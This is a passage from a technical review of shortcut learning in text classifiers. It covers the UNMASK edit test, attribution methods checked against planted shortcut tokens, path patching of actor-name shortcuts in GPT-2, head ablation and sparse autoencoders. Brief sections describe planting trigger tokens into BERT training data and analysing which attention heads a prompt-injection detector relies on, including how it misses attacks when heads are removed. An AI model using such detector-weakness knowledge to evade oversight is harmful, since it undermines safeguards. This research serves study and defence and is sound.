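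| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Yes | Yes |
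| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
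| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

Negation in the hypothesis has the lowest odds ratio of the ten, yet both models rely on it by this test. The odds ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on a cue.

The six patterns verified for RoBERTa are the ones with the most pairs, at least 93 each, while the four that failed have at most 78. Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa immune to the three patterns verified only for BERT. This is convincing for the pattern with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, where t was −0.11, but less so for the other two, where t was −1.67 and −1.38. The average changes for those two were small, but with so few pairs the test could have missed a moderate reliance.

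### The pattern with the highest odds ratio

The last pattern in the table has an odds ratio of 10.01 and fails on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. I agree with the general point, but this pattern is weak evidence for it.

Its Δp of −7.4 points is almost the same as the −7.9 for negation. On BERT, however, t was −1.64 for this pattern (p = 0.113) and −5.75 for negation. Dividing t by √n removes the influence of the number of pairs:

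1.64 / √27 = 0.32 and 5.75 / √421 = 0.28.

The changes for the failed pattern were slightly larger, relative to their spread, than those for the verified one. If the average change in this training run was close to −7.4 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −17 to +2, which includes zero but also an effect twice as large as that of negation.

If the pattern's effect were as large relative to its spread as negation's, a test with 27 pairs and a threshold of 0.01 would detect it only about 11% of the time. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test has low power, which they put at 0.34, but they argue that the small effect and the confidence interval around zero are consistent with a lack of reliance. They calculated this power from the observed effect, and *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* shows that power calculated this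 way adds no information beyond the p-value. *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* recommends looking at the confidence interval instead, which here is consistent with both no reliance and strong reliance.

There is also some evidence that BERT does rely on this pattern. According to the code, any pair that matches it also matches the broader pattern in the row above, unless the premise contains a word such as "no" or "never". BERT passed the test for the broader pattern with 47 pairs, and it would be odd for it to rely on that pattern but not the narrower one. Both models also passed the earlier screening for the narrower pattern.

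Even the odds ratio of 10.01 is uncertain. The published rates imply that only six of the 1,500 held-out pairs matched the pattern, five of them contradictions. Fisher's test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.018, the same as the published one. If one of the five contradictions had a different label, the odds ratio would be about 4.

### What else an edit changes

UNMASK normally removes all the detected patterns linked to the same label in one edit, so Δp can include the effects of several cues. In one published example, the original hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead, and the premise loses the word "all" twice. This removes four patterns at once, including the negation pattern, which counts as removed because "cannot", though a negation, isn't among the 21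 listed words.

On this pair, Δp partly measures whether the model treats "no" differently from "cannot". A model that relies equally on both words might not change its prediction. An edit that leaves another negation in place can therefore make a cue's effect look too small, while removing a cue along with other words can make its effect look too large.

Joint removal matters even more for CivilComments, where all ten patterns passed on both models. On BERT, Δp for the toxic class was −66.8 points for insults such as "idiot", −52.1 for the names of ethnic, racial and religious groups, and −39.7 for frequent use of "you". If a comment contains both a group name and an insult, the same edit removes both, so the insults may account for much of the 52.1-point drop for group names. When the edits removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed on BERT. The exception was interjections,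 which had a Δp of −24.3 points under joint removal but a p-value of 0.068 when removed alone.

The edits can also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the label (49 of 50 for CivilComments and 45 of 50 for MNLI). The five MNLI failures were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely", and all would pass under a more lenient standard.

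Even so, a failure rate of 10% could produce effects as large as those seen on MNLI. Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 on every original pair, and one edit in ten makes the pair neutral. If the model correctly lowers the probability to 0.10 for those edits and leaves the others unchanged, the average Δp is −8 points. That is about the same as the negation result, even though this model doesn't rely on the cue. The example is a worst case, because borderline edits should cause smaller drops.

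Both models received the same edits, so comparing BERT with RoBERTa partly checks whether the edits changed the correct label. For the pattern with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, RoBERTa's probabilities barely moved on average. They should have fallen if many of those edits had changed the correct label, so BERT's drop of 6.8 points probably comes from the cue. For the negation pattern as a whole, both models' probabilities fell, so the comparison can't rule out label changes.

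A language model asked to change one property of a text may also correct typos or alter the tone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this by rewriting each text twice, first to change the property and then to change it back. They then compare the two rewrites, which should share any incidental changes. To test the method, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, and measured whether starting with a vowel affected the scores of a model that rates text quality. The true effect should be close to zero. Comparing the originals with single rewrites gave a false effect that grew with the number of typos, while comparing the two rewrites gave a result near zero.

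Researchers used two comparisons to measure how a review's length affects a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Both gave effects near zero, but only the estimate from the comparison with two rewrites stayed stable as the researchers increased the share of long reviews that were positive.

For UNMASK, this would mean putting the negation back into each edited text and comparing the two rewritten versions. The comparison would cancel the effect of a general improvement in grammar, but not the effect of a change from "never" to "rarely" that the second rewrite reverses.

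Some cues also can't be tested this way because nobody can write them as a simple true-or-false expression. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples. The scope of a negation is difficult for similar reasons. Code can easily check whether a review contains both "not" and "bad", but it can't easily check whether "not" negates "bad".

### Why sentiment produced no verified patterns

For sentiment, the same procedure found ten patterns in each of SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of words such as "awful" and "brilliant". Only five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns had enough matching texts for the edit test. None passed, and the average Δp was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB. These results come from a single training run of BERT on each dataset.

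These tests provide little evidence about negation. The SST-2 pattern closest to negation matches "not enough", "less than", "not as" and three similar phrases. It has the highest odds ratio, 14.51, but judging by the published rates, it matched only five held-out sentences, all negative. Ravuru and Srivastava don't name the five patterns they tested, and one this rare was probably not among them.

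Two IMDB patterns involve negation, but neither tests how BERT handles it. One is supposed to find "favorite" near a negative or negating word, but its code accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, even inside "know", so it matches almost any long review that contains "favorite". The other matches reviews that contain "bad", "worst" or "terrible", unless they also contain a phrase such as "not bad".

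The null result also doesn't show that BERT doesn't use sentiment words. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to leave or add other words that express the same judgement. A classifier that only adds up word weights might give "terrible" and "dreadful" −2 each. Replacing one with the other would leave its score unchanged, so Δp would be zero, even though the classifier depends entirely on such words and would misclassify "not terrible".

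A large change in the score can also produce only a small change in the probability. If an edit lowers the score for the correct label from 6 to 4, the probability falls by only 1.6 points, from 99.8% to 98.2%, which is below the 3-point threshold. This is likely to matter for IMDB, where the reviews average 231 tokens and usually contain plenty of other evidence. Measuring the change in the score would avoid the problem.

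Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the null result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, they describe the patterns as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore". Elsewhere, they argue that sentiment words express the label itself and that the models encode this relevant information. BERT would ignore "terrible" on the first interpretation and use it as legitimate evidence on the second.

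The second is more plausible. Wong and colleagues could change a BERT model's label by replacing words of praise with words of criticism, which wouldn't work if the label didn't depend on those words. Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's activations, and accuracy fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. The erasure probably removed information about sentiment in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the listed words, but it shows that the model relies on information closely related to them.

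They also present the null result as a sign that the test works, because they expected it. But a test too weak to detect reliance would also give a null result. Distinguishing a working test from a weak one requires a model that is known to rely on a particular cue.

### Testing attribution methods with planted shortcuts

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) evaluates token attribution methods on models built to rely on known cues. These methods score how important each word in a text is to the prediction, and they don't require edits that preserve the label. However, different methods can disagree. On one SST-2 sentence, a gradient-based method ranked "eastwood" as the most important token for a BERT model, while LIME ranked it lowest.

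The researchers added new tokens to copies of training texts and labeled the copies according to these tokens, so that they would know the right answer in advance. The copies enlarged each dataset by 20%. In the simplest version, a single token determines the label. In another, the token affects the label only if a second token is also present, and in a third, the label depends on the order of two tokens.

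A test on new texts whose labels depended on the shortcut then confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. BERT models trained on texts containing these tokens scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the new texts could have predicted the labels.

The table shows the percentage of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT. When there are two planted tokens, this is the percentage ranked in the top two.

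| Method | SST-2: one token | SST-2: token in context | SST-2: ordered pair | IMDB: one token | IMDB: token in context | IMDB: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 87 | 96 |
| Gradient, average | 41 | 44 | 42 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Gradient times input | 29 | 58 | 31 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 71 | 58 | 71 | 99 | 62 | 61 |
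| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 98 | 88 | 77 | 99 | 77 | 71 |

The gradient measures how the score responds to a small change in each coordinate of a token's vector. The best method uses the gradient's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Averaging the coordinates works much worse, possibly because positive and negative values cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has a length of about 4.2 but an average of zero.

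The results for LIME are relevant to the word clouds for the SST sentiment model. LIME almost always found a single planted token, but it missed 12% to 29% of the tokens when two tokens determined the label together, as "not" and "bad" do. Bastings and colleagues also found that deleting words, as the word-cloud method does, worked less well on average than replacing them with a marker for unknown words. They tested explanations of whole predictions, so LIME may do better or worse when explaining a single feature.

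*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, still recommends this protocol because it provides a known answer about what the model relies on. Planted tokens are an easy case, however, because they always predict the label, unlike natural cues. Gradient length also has no sign, so it can't show which label a word supports. Attribution is therefore better for suggesting which cues to test than for replacing the edits.

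Planted shortcuts could also show how reliable UNMASK's negative results are. One could plant a cue in about 1% of the training texts, confirm that the model uses it, and count how often the edit test detects it with 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava instead chose models whose shortcuts on inference tasks were known from earlier work. This choice supports the positive results for negation and word overlap, but it doesn't show how often the test misses a rare cue.

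The pairs of original and edited texts can also help explain which features produce an effect. If replacing "a horrible war" with "a long war" lowers the positive score of many reviews, one can add up how much each feature's contribution changed. If the odd SST feature accounted for a large share of the total change, "horrible" would be raising those scores mainly through that feature.

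## Which attention heads carry a shortcut to the decision?

Editing a review can show that a word changes a classifier's output, but not how the word's influence reaches the decision layer. Only attention heads move information between words, so tracing a shortcut means finding the heads that carry it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) did this for an actor's name, a simpler cue than negation.

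### Two actors and two labels

Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of IMDB film reviews in which the name of one actor (the "good" actor) goes with positive labels and the name of another (the "bad" actor) goes with negative ones. They trained GPT-2 to classify these reviews, then tested it on reviews where the name pointed to the wrong label.

| Accuracy in percent | Without the misleading name | With the misleading name |
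|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, "bad" actor | 84.09 | 54.30 |
| Negative reviews, "good" actor | 69.91 | 33.43 |

Averaged over the two classes, accuracy falls from 77.0% to 43.9%, which is worse than guessing, so the name evidently outweighs the rest of the text in many reviews. But 77.0% is low for IMDB. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT scored 87.4% after training on only 1,700 reviews, though the tests differ. A classifier that gets less from the text may rely more on a name, so the drop could be smaller in a stronger model.

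How strongly a model learns such a cue depends on its purity, the share of reviews with the name that have the matching label, and on its frequency. If the classes are balanced and the name is otherwise unrelated to the text, the ideal weight for the name is

log [ purity / (1 − purity) ].

This is 2.2 for a purity of 90% and 4.6 for 99%. At 100%, it has no upper limit, because a larger weight always lowers the training error slightly.

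How often the name appears doesn't change the ideal weight, but it affects how quickly training approaches it. One frequency in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* is 72 reviews, which the paper gives as 0.03% of the data. This must be a misprint for 0.3%, since 0.03% would imply 240,000 reviews and IMDB has only 50,000 labelled ones. With 72 reviews in 24,000 and batches of 32, only about one batch in ten contains the name, and the model learns nothing about it from the others.

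### Splitting the score among the heads

Logit attribution is a quick way to find heads that push towards a label. In GPT-2, each head and MLP adds its output to the vector at a position, so the final vector is a sum of these outputs and the initial word vector. Let d be the "positive" weights minus the "negative" weights, and let H be what one head adds at the position where the model makes its decision. The head's attribution is

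Δ = d · H = d₁H₁ + d₂H₂ + … .

This is the contribution formula for single features, applied to everything one head writes. A negative result means that the head pushes towards "negative".

The attributions don't add up exactly because the model normalises the final vector. Suppose normalisation divides this vector by its spread, and removing one head lowers the spread from 2.0 to 1.6. Every other component's contribution then grows by 25%, even though its output is the same. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a similar formula to rank heads, and cautions that the sum of the attributions need not equal the effect of changing the heads. The approximation is rougher for BERT, which normalises the running sum itself twice in every layer. GPT-2 normalises only the copies that its heads and MLPs read, and leaves the running sum itself unnormalised until the end.

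In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) applied logit attribution to a fine-tuned classifier based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. The classifier detects prompt injections, which are texts written to manipulate a language model. They multiplied each head's attribution by estimates of the head's share in its layer and the layer's share in the network. Most of the largest scores were in the last two of the twelve layers.

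One head in the last layer pushed some texts towards "injection" and others towards "benign". When it pushed towards "injection", its average score was 0.13 on false alarms but only 0.03 on correctly detected attacks. This difference is consistent with the head responding to a misleading cue, though the scores don't show which words it responds to. Bouger and colleagues note that attributions for earlier layers are less reliable because activations there differ from those the decision layer normally receives.

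Logit attribution counts only what a head writes directly to the final vector, so it misses a head that works through other heads. It can also select too many heads. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, reports that logit attribution selected substantially more components than patching methods did, and that any cut-off was arbitrary.

### Following one route with path patching

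Path patching tests a route by changing what travels along it. To trace a name, one needs two versions of a review that differ only in the name, for example a neutral actor and the "bad" actor. The names should have the same number of tokens so that the other words keep their positions. The method then takes three forward passes, meaning three runs of the model from input to output:

1. Run the review with the neutral name and store every head's output.
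2. Run the review with the "bad" actor and store the outputs again.
3. Run the neutral version once more, but give one head, the sender, its output from the second pass. Hold the other heads at their values from the first pass, except where the route under study runs through them, and record the score.

To measure a head's direct effect on the decision layer, researchers change that head's output and hold the outputs of all other heads fixed. To test whether an early head acts through a later one, they change the early head's output and let only the later head recompute its output from the altered input. Repeating these tests for each head shows which heads affect the decision directly, and then which components supply those heads.

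Suppose inserting the sender's output lowers the positive score by 1.5 when all later components can respond. The direct route lowers it by 0.2, and the route through head 2 in layer 11 lowers it by 1.1. Most of the sender's effect then goes through that later head. Logit attribution alone wouldn't reveal this.

### From the name to the label

In the classifier that Eshuijs and colleagues trained, the early MLPs add information to the vector at the name. A few late heads, which the researchers call label heads, read this vector and push the score towards the label associated with the name. The most important is head 11.2, the third head in GPT-2's last layer (numbering starts at zero).

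Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision that bypasses the context. In GPT-2, the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a review opens with an actor's name and later calls the performance wooden, the vector at the name can't contain "wooden". A head that takes its information from that position pushes towards the same label however the review continues.

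Patching the circuit into a run without the shortcut reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. A share like this is usually computed as

(score with circuit patched − score without shortcut) / (score with shortcut − score without shortcut).

If the "bad" actor lowers a review's score from +2.0 to −1.0, patching 57% of that effect lowers the score only to +0.29. The label stays positive, so patching 57% of the effect doesn't necessarily change 57% of the labels. The remaining 43% and 31% take other paths through the model or depend on interactions outside the circuit. Even a high share wouldn't mean that the circuit works alone, because, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* points out, the rest of the model is still running during a patch.

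The heads are also specific to one training run, since the most important ones changed when Eshuijs and colleagues retrained the model. Head 11.2 therefore isn't where GPT-2 generally stores names, and anyone repairing a retrained copy of the classifier has to trace the shortcut again.

A late head that reads a single word isn't necessarily a shortcut head. Tigges and colleagues used path patching on GPT-2 small, without fine-tuning it, and found a circuit of nine heads that the model uses to complete short artificial film reviews. Some heads read adjectives and verbs such as "horrible" and "hated" directly. Two heads in layer 7 collect the sentiment at the word "movie", and later heads read it there. This route resembles the one from the actor's name to the label, but the sentiment words are legitimate evidence.

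### Tracing a head's push back to words

Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which Eshuijs and colleagues developed from these results, traces the push from a label head back to individual tokens. It can do so because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. If aⱼ is the head's attention weight for token j and oⱼ is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix, then

H = Σ aⱼoⱼ, and so d · H = Σ aⱼ(d · oⱼ).

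Each term aⱼ(d · oⱼ) is one token's share of the head's attribution. The attention weights alone are not enough, as the example below shows.

| Token | Attention weight aⱼ | Effect if read fully, d · oⱼ | Share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's name | 0.5 | −3.0 | −1.50 |
| Comma | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.04 |
| "dull" | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |

The comma gets nearly as much attention as the name but hardly affects the score. HTA gives each token a sign, which gradient length doesn't, and it works without the hundreds of altered copies of the text that LIME needs.

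Eshuijs and colleagues report that HTA detects the name shortcuts effectively. They could check its results because they knew which cue the model had learned, as Bastings and colleagues did with their planted tokens. This is an easy test, though, because a name that decides the label by itself should be easier to detect than a cue that works only in combination with another word.

HTA assigns credit to positions, and by the last layer a position may hold information from several words. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment stored at commas, so when HTA gives a comma a large share of the credit, that credit may belong to the clause before it. Negation makes the results even harder to interpret. If the model has already combined "not" with "bad" at the position of "bad", a label head that reads this position will push towards "positive", and HTA will list "bad" as evidence of praise. This looks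 just like the puzzling word cloud in the SST model, even though the model has handled the negation correctly.

One can check for this by removing the "not" and running HTA again. If the share for "bad" turns negative, its positive sign came from the negation.

### Disabling heads as a repair

Eshuijs and colleagues report that selectively deactivating the few heads that carry the shortcut reduces the classifier's reliance on the names. This repair requires no retraining, but it removes everything else those heads do, so one also has to measure accuracy on ordinary reviews.

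Results from other models show that how well the repair works depends on how concentrated the shortcut is. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines a transformer that often follows the names in its input even after the researchers have swapped them. Replacing one head's output with its average lowered the rate of these errors by at most 8.8 points, or 7 of 80 test items. No replacement lowered accuracy with the original names by more than 2.5 points, but the researchers measured this on only 40 items, so 2.5 points is a single item. The 8.8-point drop is probably an overestimate, since it is the largest of hundreds of effects measured on 80 items and so partly reflects chance.

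Removing more heads helped only a little. With the top ten set to zero, the model still followed the swapped names 65.0% of the time on new material, and its accuracy with the original names was 86.6%. In a separate test, removing all 16 heads in layer 12 lowered the error rate from 66.9% to 54.7%. Over half of the answers still followed the names, so disabling a small set of heads would not remove this shortcut.

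Bouger and colleagues found similar redundancy in their injection detector. They removed the six heads with the highest scores on correctly detected attacks and tested the model on 30,000 texts, one third of them attacks. It missed 257 more attacks than before, about 2.6% of all the attacks, and labelled 50 more harmless texts correctly. Its F1 score fell by only 0.014. They conclude that the six heads have a causal role but that other heads compensate when these are removed. They compared three ways of choosing the six heads but didn't test removing six at random, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to these heads.

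### Why "not" is harder than a name

A name should have no effect on whether a review is classified as favourable, so a head that uses one to push towards a label makes the classifier worse. But "not" should lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad". A head that attends to "not" may be passing on a fixed association with complaints, or supplying information that an MLP needs to interpret "not bad". Removing the head could therefore remove both the shortcut and the classifier's ability to interpret negation.

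The damage would hardly show in accuracy on ordinary reviews. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain a negation, so losing five points on those sentences and none on the others would lower overall accuracy by only 0.9 points.

In the generative models that Zhou and colleagues studied, the shortcut heads are in later layers than the heads that help build the negated meaning. A fine-tuned classifier might have the same arrangement, but the most closely related studies each leave part of this question unanswered.

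Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, studied sentiment in GPT-2 without fine-tuning it. He trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations, then swapped one whole layer's activations at a time between inputs such as "nice" and "not nice". For simple negation, swapping the last layer had the largest effect. The label heads for actors' names are at the same depth. Hatua concludes that the late layers integrate context.

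This is weak evidence about where GPT-2 processes negation. The linear classifier reads the last layer, so swapping activations there replaces most of what it reads, whether the model combined the words in layer 11 or layer 4. The same would be true of any change in sentiment, and in Hatua's tests 13 of 15 types of change had nearly the same three most important layers. Al Mofael and colleagues found the largest effects in layers 4 to 6 of the same model, although their measure also has problems.

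*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) tests individual attention heads in models that match medical images with descriptions, including fine-tuned models. The researchers set each of the 96 heads in the text encoder to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the match between an image and a negated description changed. But a head that affects the match for "no pneumonia" may affect the match for "pneumonia" just as much, so identifying a negation head also requires running the test on the affirmative description.

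In *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, Zhao and Bethard (2020) measured whether BERT's attention heads attend from words within a negation's scope to the negation cue, such as "not". According to a review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), several heads did so consistently even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the models to find negation scope made the heads more sensitive to it on average. However, only the smaller models improved compared with a control task, and Zhao and Bethard see this as evidence that only those models encode negation in a shallow way. Attention to "not" also doesn't show what a head does with the word, or whether the label depends on it.

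The last layers are still a sensible place to look for label heads in BERT. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) cites Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changes the heads in the last two layers most.

### An experiment that would separate the two roles

One could fine-tune BERT on two sets of short reviews that differ only in how often "not" appears with each label. The phrases below stand for many different wordings.

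| Reviews of the type | "good" | "bad" | "not good" | "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Skewed set | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 |

Each set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and in both the model has to combine the words to get every label right. But a model that labels every review containing "not" negative and every other review positive is right 90% of the time on the skewed set and 50% of the time on the balanced set. Heads that push towards "negative" whenever "not" appears should therefore be stronger after training on the skewed set.

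To measure what a head does, compare the scores of "so good", "so bad", "not good" and "not bad" with the head in place and without it. Let G be the change in score from "so good" to "not good", and B the change from "so bad" to "not bad". Then

average effect of "not" = (G + B) / 2, and combination effect = (B − G) / 2.

A pure shortcut has an average effect but no combination effect. Here is what one might see in a model that has learned both.

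| | "so good" | "so bad" | "not good" | "not bad" | Average effect | Combination effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +2 | −2 | −3 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| Without a shortcut head | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | 0 | 4 |
| Without a head needed to combine the words | +2 | −2 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Without a head that does both | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is a successful repair. In the last row, the average effect is also zero, but the model now ignores negation altogether. A test that measured only reliance on "not" would count this as a success. Logit attribution wouldn't be enough for this experiment, because a head that only moves information about "not" to the position of "bad" may write nothing that favours either label.

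A classifier that agreed with people would have a slightly negative average effect rather than zero, about 8% of the size of its combination effect. The average shifts that Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured in people's ratings of negated words give an average effect of −0.07 and a combination effect of 0.86. This is only a rough guide, because the ratings come from different words in the two groups.

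The experiment also needs a control for heads that matter to every decision. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), a study of a language model on clinical notes, ran its head test at points in the text where nothing was being decided. The test still classed 309 of 1,600 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful after correcting for the number of tests. For negation, one could replace "so" with "very", which should change little, and discount heads that matter just as much for that replacement.

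Researchers should also choose heads on one set of sentences and remove them on another, as in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026). That study determines whether each head supports or suppresses the correct answer, then removes the heads separately and together on new prompts. Removing them together can reveal effects that single removals miss when heads are redundant. Several training runs are also necessary, because the name heads changed between runs.

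Swapping a head's output between "so bad" and "not bad" would disrupt the model less than deleting it, because the head's other functions would be preserved. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses such swaps in generative models to distinguish heads and MLP neurons that suppress the original answer from those that favour particular alternatives. This distinction is harder to see in a two-label classifier, because lowering "negative" and raising "positive" have the same effect on its score.

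If the same heads carry both effects, one could block attention between specific tokens instead of removing whole heads. Blocking attention from CLS to "not" in the late layers would stop a label head from using the word directly, while "bad" could still receive information from "not" in earlier layers. This would preserve the combination effect only if BERT combines the words at "bad". If BERT combines them at CLS, the block would remove both the shortcut and the correct handling of "not bad".

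## Do sparse autoencoders give clearer features to inspect?

Tracing attention heads can show how the influence of "not" reaches the CLS vector, but each of that vector's 768 coordinates may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these into features that each respond to one thing.

### How an SAE rewrites a vector

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the vector h into a longer list of unit activations z, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

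z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec.

Here dⱼ is the decoder direction of unit j, which the unit adds to the rebuilt vector ĥ when active. The function σ enforces sparsity. In a TopK SAE, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Nadipalli instead added a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, which pushes most of them towards zero.

Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, give the usual loss for a TopK SAE:

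loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖² + α × auxiliary loss,

where h̄ is the average vector in the batch. If the first term is 0.05, the SAE misses 5% of the variation in the vectors. The auxiliary loss counteracts "dead" units, which have stopped activating on any text.

This loss weights errors in all directions equally, but the decision layer depends on some directions more than others. Suppose the vectors vary along two directions. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and a decision weight of 0, and the second has a standard deviation of 1 and a decision weight of 5. An SAE that reproduces only the first direction misses about 1% of the variance (1/101) but loses all the information that determines the label. Le Bail and colleagues therefore measure recovery accuracy, the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same when ĥ replaces h.

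### From a unit to a class score

The decision layer has no weights for SAE units, but one can calculate them by putting the rebuilt vector into the formula for the score:

score = Σ zⱼ(w · dⱼ) + w · b_dec + b + w · (h − ĥ).

The number w · dⱼ can be called unit j's effective weight, because it does for the unit what a decision weight does for a coordinate. With the two-coordinate weights w = (1.2, −0.8) and a decoder direction of (0.6, −0.8), the effective weight is 0.72 + 0.64 = 1.36, so an activation of 0.5 adds 0.68 to the score. The last term is the part of the score that the SAE does not explain.

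Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, multiply the effective weight by the difference in the unit's average activation between the two classes:

Iⱼ = (w · dⱼ)(average zⱼ on positive texts − average zⱼ on negative texts).

Iⱼ is the difference in average contribution from the earlier comparison of importance measures, applied to a single unit. Sorting units by Iⱼ could also be a quick way to search for opposite-sentiment features. A unit that raises the positive score but is more active on negative reviews has a negative Iⱼ, so it would appear toward the negative end of the list.

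The formula works only where the vector feeds directly into the decision layer. In BERT, this is the final CLS vector, provided there is no pooling step. A last-layer unit that fires at the word "horrible" does not affect the label, however clear its meaning, because the decision layer does not use the vector at that position. In an earlier layer, such a unit could affect the label through later attention heads, but measuring that effect would require ablation. Units at CLS affect the label directly, but they respond to whole texts, so they are harder to link to particular words.

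### Why praise and criticism need separate units

In most SAEs, σ also sets negative values to zero, so a unit's activation is never negative. Wong and colleagues found a coordinate in the SST model that rises with "likable" and falls with "irritating". An ordinary SAE needs two units to represent this coordinate, one for praise and one for criticism. In 2026, researchers proposed signed variants whose units can take negative values, so one unit can cover both ends of a scale.

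Non-negative units are easier to interpret in one respect. A non-negative unit with a positive effective weight can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, whereas a coordinate with a positive weight can also lower the score when its activation is negative.

In the earlier toy model of film reviews, an SAE could explain the odd feature completely. That model had the features h₁ = y − n and h₂ = −0.5y + n, where y is the verdict and n shows whether the plot is grim. Both had a weight of +2, although h₂ behaved like a detector of negative words. The vector can also be written as

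h = y × (1, −0.5) + n × (−1, 1).

The verdict direction has an effective weight of 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the grim-plot direction has an effective weight of −2 + 2 = 0. If an SAE found these directions, the puzzle would be solved, because we would see that grim plots have no effect on the score.

However, an SAE might find a different solution that is even sparser.

| SAE with two active units per review | Added to score | SAE with one active unit per review | Added to score |
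|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable verdict | +1 | Favourable, grim plot | +1 |
| Hostile verdict | −1 | Favourable, no grim plot | +1 |
| Grim plot | 0 | Hostile, grim plot | −1 |
| No grim plot | 0 | Hostile, no grim plot | −1 |

Both versions rebuild every vector perfectly, but the sparsity rule favours the one on the right. Its first unit fires on reviews full of grim words and raises the positive score, so it would look like an opposite-sentiment feature. But it fires only on favourable reviews, so raising the positive score isn't a fault, and its Iⱼ is positive. A word cloud alone wouldn't show this.

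### Units before and after fine-tuning

Nadipalli trained SAEs on layers 3, 6 and 12 of BERT-base, before and after fine-tuning. In each case, he picked the three units whose activations varied most and plotted their activation on every word of selected test sentences.

After fine-tuning on film reviews, a unit in layer 12 responded strongly to "The plot was predictable and the acting was terrible" but did not activate significantly on "The plot was unpredictable and the acting was brilliant." In the version fine-tuned on app reviews, a unit responded to "good" and "easy" but hardly at all to a sentence with "horrible" and "hard". Non-negative units would be expected to respond in this one-sided way. Before fine-tuning, the plotted units in this layer responded to most words in both kinds of sentence.

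The change in the middle layer was less obvious. On "I love this movie!", the unit in layer 6 responded to every word before fine-tuning and mainly to CLS and the separator token afterwards. This may mean the fine-tuned model already collects information at these tokens halfway through its layers.

The evidence is weak because three units out of 1,024 are too few to represent a layer, and a unit's activation can vary greatly without affecting the label. If Nadipalli's classifier uses the final CLS vector in the usual way, a layer-12 unit's activation at "terrible" can't affect the prediction. The two sentences also differ in two words, and their only negation cue is the prefix in "unpredictable", so they can't show how the unit responds to negated words.

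### Training the SAE together with a classifier

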